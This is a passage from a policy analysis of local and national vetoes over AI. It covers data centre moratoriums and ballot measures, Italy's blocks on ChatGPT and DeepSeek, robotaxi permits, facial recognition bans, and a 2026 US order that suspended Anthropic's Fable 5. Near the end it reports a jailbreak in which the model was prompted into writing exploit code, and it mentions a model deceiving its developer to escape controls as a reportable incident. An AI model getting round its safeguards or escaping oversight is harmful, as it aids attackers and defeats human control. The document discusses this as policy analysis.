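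Compensation can't settle AI's wider risks in this way. The Federation of American Scientists sorted the terms of its ten agreements into fifteen subjects, from taxes to lighting, and none concerns how anyone trains, tests or uses a model. The companies that sign often can't promise anything about models. In Lancaster, the developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, would provide the buildings, CoreWeave would rent out computing power, and CoreWeave's customers would decide what to run. Even if one of those customers had joined the negotiations, Lancaster could have given consent only on its own behalf. If a model running there helped somebody attack a hospital in another country, the patients would have had no say in the agreement and no share of the $20.25 million.

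## Local resistance to data centres in 2025 and 2026

Benefit agreements suit places that would host a data centre on the right terms, but in 2026 hundreds of local governments refused data centres or paused applications. Jason Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, reports in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) that governments in 445 of the 3,222 US counties had adopted 603 restrictions by October 2026, 534 of them that year. Miklian matched an inventory of moratoriums and bans to a list of 2,191 data centre projects to find out when communities act and whether that stops construction.

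Miklian's count includes a county if even one town in it has adopted a restriction, so many of the 445 counties still have plenty of land where a developer can apply to build.

### Restrictions without a project

Miklian considers Birmingham, Alabama, a typical case. After a public hearing in March 2026, the city council voted unanimously for a 180-day pause on applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more while it wrote rules for them. The pause did not affect two projects that were already seeking permits.

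Miklian's list contained no data centre project in 256 (57.5%) of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions. Another 147 had a project by the time of their first restriction, nine got one only afterwards, and the dates were unclear for 33. Counties with a project were still far more likely to adopt restrictions (27% did, against 10% of the others), but most American counties have never had one.

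Some of the 256 may have known of a project that Miklian's sources missed, since developers often keep their plans secret. Others reacted to projects proposed nearby. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, on the Minnesota side of the border. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached neighbouring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no proposal, but it adopted a moratorium through 2031 out of concern for its water supply.

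When a developer announced a project, local governments tended to respond quickly or not at all. In the counties that Miklian followed, 33 first restrictions came within six months of the first announcement, nine in the next six months, and twelve in the year after that. Most of the counties adopted no restrictions. In an ordinary month, about 0.1% of counties adopted their first restriction, and in the six months after an announcement the monthly rate was about 1.8 percentage points higher.

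### Maine and New York

Maine nearly became the first state to halt large data centres. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped their construction until November 2027 and created a council to evaluate new proposals, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). The House passed it on 6 April, and Governor Mills vetoed it later that month. In the veto letter, quoted in Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*, Mills called a pause "appropriate" but objected that the bill would stop a project in the town of Jay that had "strong local support from its host community and region". Melanie Sachs, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, replied that the veto put electricity customers, the grid and the environment at risk.

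In Maine, the governor protected a town that wanted a data centre from a legislature that opposed it. A statewide moratorium gives communities no more say, because it adds a second veto above theirs that also binds places that would have agreed to a data centre.

Three months later, on 14 July, New York Governor Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, while officials worked out how to measure their demand for power and water, according to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. Brookings reports that the order suspends state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts.

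Towns in New York had already begun to act on their own. In May, more than 350 residents of Lysander, near Syracuse, came to a board meeting about a proposed 300-megawatt data centre on a 120-acre site, and the board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The moratorium was due to end in November, but the governor's order will block the project for longer, because a data centre of that size now needs a state permit that it cannot get until the order ends.

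### The votes of November 2026

Voters were even more hostile to data centres than councils were. On 3 November the restrictive side won all 42 of the local questions that Miklian counted, with between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%. Party made little difference. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. The restrictive side won 79.7% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7%.

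Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, has slightly different totals. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 measures on the same day, 40 of which went against data centres. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) puts the total at 46 of 47 for the year up to 13 November, including six earlier votes that were all restrictive.

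The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra review of certain industrial developments, including data centres. Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centres, which excludes Harwood, and Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) follows the same rule. Without Harwood, Ballotpedia lists 40 restrictive results and Miklian lists 42. Both lists include 13 questions that asked voters to permit or support data centres, all of which failed. Miklian lists 29 restrictions that voters approved, and Ballotpedia lists 27. A few other measures must also differ, because Miklian's list covers eight states and Ballotpedia's covers ten.

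These votes varied widely in force. Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were advisory. Six binding votes refused permission in specific cases, four of them for separate pieces of land in Wilmington, Ohio. The restrictions that passed ranged from six-month pauses to outright bans. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a veto over any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

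A question usually reaches the ballot because local people are already angry, so the results can't be read as a national poll. But opposition extended beyond the places that voted. Ohio had 21 of the measures on Ballotpedia's list, and an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of people in the state favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and its board had lowered the size at which it would apply from 25,000 square feet to 2,500.

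### Whether early restrictions stopped construction

To see whether restrictions work, Miklian examined the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. Of these, 110 were in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of those 110 (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

Most of that gap comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which left those projects ten months at most to break ground, while many of the others had years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and allowed for their size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more. Early restrictions may have stopped some projects, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

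| Projects | Number | Construction started | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction in the county | 110 | 16% | 7.9 points lower |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 24% | 1.4 points lower |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 3% | 20.2 points lower |
| All other projects | 788 | 47% | Comparison group |

Miklian found that restrictions worked best where residents had not organised beforehand, which was the opposite of the expected result. Where the records showed protests or other opposition before the vote, developers started building about as often as they did elsewhere. Where the records showed no opposition, developers had started one project out of 39.

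Miklian's explanation is that a permit application gives residents something definite to organise against, but a moratorium that covers only new applications comes too late to stop that project. In Birmingham, for example, opponents of the DC Blox data centre's expansion got a moratorium that exempted the expansion. Another explanation is that a council that restricts data centres without pressure from residents probably never wanted the project, so the developer would have struggled there anyway.

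The records of opposition are also weak. Language models checked the excerpts behind a sample of 100 entries in one of the four sources and found full evidence for the named group in only seven and partial evidence in ten. If many protests are missing or misdated, the division between the 71 projects and the 39 may be unreliable.

It is also unclear whether restrictions caused the cancellations. By October developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came first in eight of those cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both happened in the same month in the other six.

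Miklian also matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's moratorium has no force outside the city. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but exempted a data centre that the company Nebius was already planning, and Miklian still counts it among the 110. Removing it widens the adjusted gap only slightly, to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero. Such mismatches would tend to hide a real effect, so a study that checked which rules applied to each site might find a larger one.

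Miklian's abstract is more confident than the paper's tables justify. It describes a "strong proximity spillover effect", in which one county's restriction leads its neighbours to follow. The test for this effect, on neighbouring counties where the same opposition group was active, rests on five adoptions. Its interval runs from −1.2 to 12.7 points, and Miklian calls the result inconclusive later in the paper. The abstract also suggests that local news coverage triggers more successful resistance. But among counties with enough follow-up, 11 of 82 with documented coverage later adopted a restriction, compared with 10 of 82 without it. The abstract also treats all 42 ballot questions as data centre proposals that voters rejected, when 29 of them were restrictions that voters approved.

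In the introduction, Miklian goes further and claims that restrictions adopted in the first six months are the most likely to halt construction. His main comparison can't show this, because it compares projects under early restrictions with all other projects, including those in counties that adopted no restrictions, rather than with projects under late restrictions alone.

The counts of restrictions are on firmer ground, though Miklian's source for them flagged 234 of the 603 for further checking.

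### Why the threat to leave is weak

Companies have long bargained with local governments by threatening to build somewhere else. Mayors who want the tax revenue will cut taxes or speed up permits to keep the project. Miklian argues that this threat is much less effective against people who want the project gone. Residents who oppose a data centre would welcome its move to the next county. Data centres also create few permanent jobs, so residents have less to lose than they would if a car factory left.

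The argument explains why so many places could refuse some of the world's richest companies. It works best before a developer has chosen a site, because a council can then announce its terms or its refusal without disappointing anyone in particular. Once a company has bought land and signed contracts, it has more reason to fight for the site, and officials have promises to defend. Residents of Waterloo, Iowa, learned that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. They pressed for a pause, and the council adopted one.

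But officials usually hold the veto, and many of them want the money. State legislators may want it even more, since a state could lose an industry rather than a single project if hundreds of its counties are reluctant to host data centres. Miklian counted 438 state bills on data centres, almost all active in 2025 or 2026, and some would take decisions away from local councils.

The same reasoning explains why refusing a project can so easily push it elsewhere. Residents who win when a developer leaves have no reason to care where it goes, unless the new site is close enough to affect them. Miklian suggests that researchers track each developer's next proposal to see who faces it, but did not do so.

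### Counting the billions

The figures newspapers quote for blocked investment come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its first report found that opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion over two years, according to Exponent (2025). Data Center Watch then put the total at $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 alone and $156 billion for the whole year.

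Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. The value of blocked or delayed projects fell to $68 billion in the second quarter.

These totals are hard to interpret. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and its public summary doesn't explain how it decides that opposition caused a delay, how long a delay must last to count, or what happens to the total when a delayed project goes ahead. The headline totals add delayed projects to blocked ones, so a $10 billion campus that opens three months late may count as much as one that is never built.

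A few very large projects can also greatly change a quarter's total. There were only 20 projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global, or almost $5 billion each on average. The 75 projects in early 2026 averaged $1.7 billion. A county that bans data centres before anyone applies adds nothing to the total, because there is no project to value. The dollar figure could therefore fall while restrictions spread, which may be part of what happened in mid-2026.

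Some of the blocked projects might never have been built anyway. McKibben reports in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* that a developer may apply for permits in four or five places for a single data centre, and cites an estimate that there are five to ten times as many grid connection requests as data centres that companies will build. If a developer applies in five counties and four refuse, a tracker could record four blocked projects even though the developer builds its data centre in the fifth.

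Other problems delay data centres too. Hiar (2026) reports in *Data center construction delays grow* that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the projects due in 2026 to be late, because of shortages of power and grid equipment as well as opposition. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, blame the slowdown mainly on weak revenue. They cite an October forecast by the advisory firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion from it. Some developers may blame local opposition for delays caused by a lack of money.

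### The effect on frontier AI

Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but opposes the campaign against data centres, reports that Arvind Narayanan's estimate of a five-to-ten-hour delay from a one-year state ban assumes that nobody builds the refused data centres elsewhere. The delay would be shorter in practice, because developers usually can build elsewhere.

Any such estimate also depends on the state's share of new computing capacity and on how strongly AI progress depends on that capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would have hosted 1% of the year's new capacity. If progress slowed in exact proportion, the ban would delay it by 1% of a year, or 88 hours. For the delay to be only five to ten hours, about a thousandth of a year, progress would have to depend on new capacity about a tenth as strongly, or the state's share would have to be nearer 0.1%.

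The estimate may be about right for a small state but much too low for a large one. If the delay were exactly proportional to the capacity lost, and none of that capacity were built elsewhere, a ban in a state with 10% of new capacity would cause a delay of about five weeks. Even that is short compared with the months or years a legislature needs to pass a law on frontier models.

Multiplying the estimate by fifty would not give the effect of a national ban. When one state refuses projects, the others have room for them, but each further refusal leaves fewer places to go. Noahpinion, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, points out that data centres in Texas would serve AI progress as well as those in New York, but adds that Texas is now pausing too. Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of projects. If the largest states stayed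 closed for years, developers would run short of sites, and the effect on AI could be far larger than the sum of the effects of separate bans.

Masley knows of no local restriction that has blocked a frontier training campus. The closest case was in Saline Township, Michigan, where developers planned a $7 billion campus for Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI and its partners. The township board refused to rezone the farmland in September 2025. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the board settled and let the project go ahead. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) describes residents still protesting that December, worried about their electricity rates and water.

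Saline's board formally had a veto but could not afford to defend it against a company with billions at stake. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers elsewhere have begun to sue over refusals and have already won some cases. Restrictions also tend to exempt projects already under way, as Birmingham's and Independence's did, and the largest AI companies secured many of their sites before the wave of moratoriums.

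People who want to stop frontier AI altogether have reason to look for a different veto, because chips kept out of one data centre can go into another. David Krueger, who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters want a pause on AI itself, and that the way to get one is to target the chips. He may be right about what voters want, but the ballot results can't settle it, because the ballot questions were only about data centres.

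### Where the refused projects go

A moratorium gives a developer a strong reason to move. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Moving to a county that can approve the project six months sooner is therefore worth a great deal, even if land costs more there.

The clearest case of such a move is in and around Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory there, near mostly Black neighbourhoods, and ran gas turbines for months before it had an air permit. After residents protested, the county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025. For its next data centre in the area, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators at first treated them as temporary and let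 them run without a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has since sued xAI.

The protests in Memphis never blocked the campus, and the computers kept running. The company mainly moved its power source, to a state with easier rules but only a few miles from the people of south Memphis. The threat to leave is strong again in a case like this, because residents can lose their say over the pollution and still be exposed to it. *The Human Cost Of Compute*, in the newsletter rokosbas, repeats a claim that nitrogen dioxide near the Memphis site rose 79% after operations began. It gives no method, and the area has other heavy industry, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the turbines added.

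The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* and its companion guide, *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, cite such moves as one reason for moratoriums that cover more than one city or county.

Nobody has traced enough refused projects to know where they usually end up. The history of hazardous waste suggests they would go to places less able to organise, which are often poorer. Data centres may not follow that pattern, because Schneier and Sanders observe that opposition to them seems fiercest in lower-income communities. Access to news may matter more than income. In 60% of counties with three or more news outlets, local or regional reporters had covered a project by the month it first appeared in Miklian's records, compared with 40% of counties with fewer outlets. Residents had taken some action by then in 22 of 95 counties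 with verified coverage and 9 of 96 without it. However, Miklian found that counties without coverage eventually adopted restrictions about as often.

The number of available places is also shrinking. Superior and Harpersville barred new data centres because a project was nearby, so a developer refused in one town may find that the next already has a moratorium. But Miklian's list shows no restriction in about 2,800 counties, and some places want the business, as Jay did.

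It is just as hard to say how much local harm the restrictions have prevented. The 256 counties with no recorded project had no harm to prevent yet, though a ban may have kept developers from proposing one. Birmingham's two exempt projects can still go ahead, so the benefit there depends on whether the new rules improve later projects. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes governments using their pauses to write such rules. Miklian lists approval under changed terms as one possible result of a dispute but counts only projects that started or stopped, so the count leaves out cases where a restriction led to a data centre that is quieter or uses less water.

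A 300-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes. While Lysander's moratoriums last, the town is spared the building, the noise and the traffic. If the developer builds in another county served by the same utility, people there get all of those, and Lysander's residents may still pay more for their electricity.

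## Vetoes over AI systems in use

A developer that Lysander turns away can build in another county and serve the same customers, but a company shut out of Italy loses its Italian customers wherever its servers are. Governments that control a market, a city's streets or a police force can therefore demand changes that a county board can't. Some companies have changed the product to get back in, some have ignored the refusal, and others have simply resumed later.

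### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI did not tell people what it collected about them, had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data, sometimes produced false statements about real people, and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days before the order, a software bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, and it blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March.

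In mid-April the Garante published its requirements for OpenAI. By the end of the month, the company had to explain its use of data, give a legal basis for it, ask new users their age, and let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data or have false statements about themselves corrected or erased. It had until 30 September to put a working age-verification system in place.

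ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, an age question for Italian users, and a form that let anyone in Europe object to the use of their data for training. It said it could not yet correct false statements, so it offered to erase them. The model itself stayed the same, but the Garante had objected mainly to how OpenAI handled data, and the veto changed that, including for people outside Italy. The Garante did not rule on the original training until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training without an adequate legal basis and for failing to report the bug. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

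In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the four-week block and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose at the same time, so many people probably bypassed the block instead of waiting for it to end.

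OpenAI had good reason to comply. Italy has nearly 60 million people, and other European data regulators had begun asking the same questions. These regulators have formal rules for settling shared cases.

After DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese company what data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered a block on 30 January. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still reach the website.

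DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so other companies could run copies. The Garante's main worry was data going to China, and Italians could avoid that by switching to a copy on an American or European server. Switching would not have helped if the danger had been the model's ability to assist with a weapon, because every copy would have had the same ability.

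Italy's competition authority later had more success with a narrower complaint, that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case around the start of 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings.

### Robotaxis

San Francisco had no veto over driverless taxis, and California overruled its objections. On 10 August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. City transport officials and the fire chief had asked the commission to hold back. The fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. John Reynolds, one of the three who voted yes, had worked for Cruise as a lawyer.

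On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues a separate permit, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not at first shown officials the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed.

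Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, and Cruise never ran a driverless service again.

The city had complained about blocked fire engines, but nobody in the August debate had predicted that a car might try to pull over with a person underneath it. A refusal that month might not have prevented the crash, since Cruise already had driverless cars on the city's streets. The state's power to withdraw a permit after the crash did more for safety than an earlier local veto probably would have. The city's complaint was justified, though. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets by stopping at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. A 2024 California law also addressed the firefighters' complaint. Since July 2026, it has required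 companies to move their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.

Some places still keep Waymo out. New York requires a human driver, and in February 2026 Governor Hochul withdrew a proposal to let robotaxis operate commercially outside New York City. In Boston, city councillors have proposed requiring a person in every car. Drivers' unions back these rules, partly to protect jobs.

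Waymo's crash record makes bans on driverless cars harder to defend on safety grounds. By Waymo's count, its cars drove 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. They had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and about 80% fewer that caused any injury. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, a figure chosen for illustration, they would have 40 over 10 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have 8. A state that kept the cars out for that many miles would have 32 more injury crashes, which would not be counted as robotaxi accidents.

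Waymo chose the comparison, and most of its miles were in places with mild weather, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe its cars would be in a Boston winter. The 127 million miles are also too few to settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths, because American drivers kill roughly 1.3 people per 100 million miles and would be expected to kill only one or two over that distance.

A good average safety record can also hide a particular fault. In Austin, Texas, the school district recorded about 20 occasions in the 2025–26 school year when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Texas does not let its cities regulate driverless cars, so the district could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding. Waymo declined, and later recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. A local veto limited to certain streets and times might have protected children without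 keeping the cars out of the city.

### Facial recognition

A city's ban on facial recognition binds its own police, but crimes and databases cross city lines. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the city's 2019 ban. The police department called the requests unauthorised, and the city imposed no penalty. Police in Austin, which passed its ban in 2020, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force.

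New Orleans had a similar problem with a private organisation. The city banned face recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed the police to use it to search for suspects in violent crimes if they reported each search to the council. The Post found in 2025 that a non-profit, Project NOLA, had been sending officers automatic alerts from its own network of face-recognition cameras. The police superintendent stopped the alerts that spring.

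The bans probably did reduce use of the technology, since a force without one might run many more searches than these. But a search borrowed from another force can escape the checks that an open programme would have. Detroit's police can still use the software, but a 2024 legal settlement, reached after officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams on a false match, barred arrests based on a face match alone and required officers to disclose the technology's weaknesses. In Austin, by contrast, a defendant might never have learned that a neighbouring force had searched for their face.

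### What the state frontier laws require

None of the three states with laws on frontier models can hold back a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls the law's main distinguishing feature. An auditor who found serious faults would report them, but the developer could still release the model.

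Legislators in two of these states tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar ban, but the amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated replaced it with duties like California's. Even under those bans, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have acted only through a court.

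Under SB 53, developers would probably not have to report a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, unless it led to serious harm. The law requires them to report critical safety incidents, such as deaths from a stolen model or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. In June 2026, however, the federal government intervened over a single jailbreak.

### The order of 12 June 2026

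Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

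Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, but also makes competing ones. Amazon's report reached the government, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter imposed the licence requirement for foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, which led the company to shut off both models for everybody.

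Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter did not explain the danger in detail and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The letter used an "is informed" notice, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would help.

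The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 send it questions and receive answers without seeing its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated this kind of remote computing as a service outside the rules. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, the department's best reply may be that extensive access could transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers to a huge number of questions. However, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner finished software as a release of its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software.

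Anthropic tested several other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found them too. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration code. If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with another model that evening. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though, and officials may have known something they did not share. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, argues in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* that if people could easily get round Fable 5's safeguards, the risk could be large enough to justify intervention.

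The shutdown also took tools away from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it weakened the cyber defences of allied countries. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a listed group of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, all American companies or federal agencies.

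The controls ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifier blocks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The finding about the old safeguards is odd, since their supposed weakness was the reason for the order.

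The order therefore changed the product, though partly for the worse. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Some users also found that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in an AI newsletter.

Anthropic also made promises about future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from the letter that lifted the controls: the company had to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing its models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

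OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request before a wider release in July. This resembles the behaviour of hazardous waste companies that avoided neighbourhoods likely to fight them, except that OpenAI had nowhere else to go, so it changed the release date. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary testing process, a threat that makes the process close to compulsory.

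### Speed, expertise and accountability

The June order was much faster than the older cases, and the public learned less about the reasons for it.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Cruise in California | Fable 5 worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the order | 10 days after the data leak | 22 days after the crash | 3 days after release |
| Length of the suspension | 4 weeks | Driverless service never resumed | 18 days |
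| Public reasons | Four listed faults | Unsafe cars and missing video | None from the department at the time |
| Conditions for return | Published, with dates | Published steps for a new application | Negotiated in private |

Acting quickly helps when the danger is real. If Amazon's researchers had found a universal jailbreak, a few days of hearings could have given attackers time to use it. The Cambridge board that reviewed gene experiments took about four months, which worked because the scientists had to wait. With a model already in use, hundreds of millions of people would keep using it while a panel learned about the subject.

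The federal government also had access to far more expertise than any county board, but it is unclear how much of it officials used. Kessler told the committee that CAISI, not the export bureau, does the technical assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). A normal export licence also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but "is informed" letters can skip that step, and this one did. The president's June order had divided model testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the main role. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release, yet an outside company found the method that alarmed officials. That supports Landau's case for several independent checkers, but there was no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was.

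Anthropic and several other companies have since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work.

Local officials are generally easier to hold to account. When Lysander's board voted for its moratorium, the room held more than 350 residents who could vote the members out. Fable 5's users learned of the order from Anthropic. On 18 June, some members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask about the order's wider effects (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued five days later. The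 House hearing took place in July, after the models had returned. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to single companies.

Users abroad had even less say. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI systems.

The secrecy also left room for suspicion about motives, because officials published no evidence and outsiders could not tell whether the June order was connected to an earlier dispute. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and a judge had temporarily blocked that decision. After the June order, the Defense Department's chief information officer wrote that some things mattered more than a "pre-IPO valuation",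 an apparent reference to Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports a federal power to block models in extraordinary cases, but told Defense One (*Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*) that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism".

### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed bills to replace this improvised veto with a statutory one, but none had become law by early December 2026.

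| Proposal | Power over a model | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before release | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Temporary emergency suspension | In House committees since July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdown order | Introduced in the House in July |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft | Block on unsafe releases | Talks stalled in September |
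| SAFE AI Act | Details still to come | Outline published in November |

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to requiring approval for every frontier model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or pay steep daily fines. But the bill would only require developers to take part in the tests. A developer could apparently still release a model that did badly, unless Congress later acted on the department's plan for permanent oversight.

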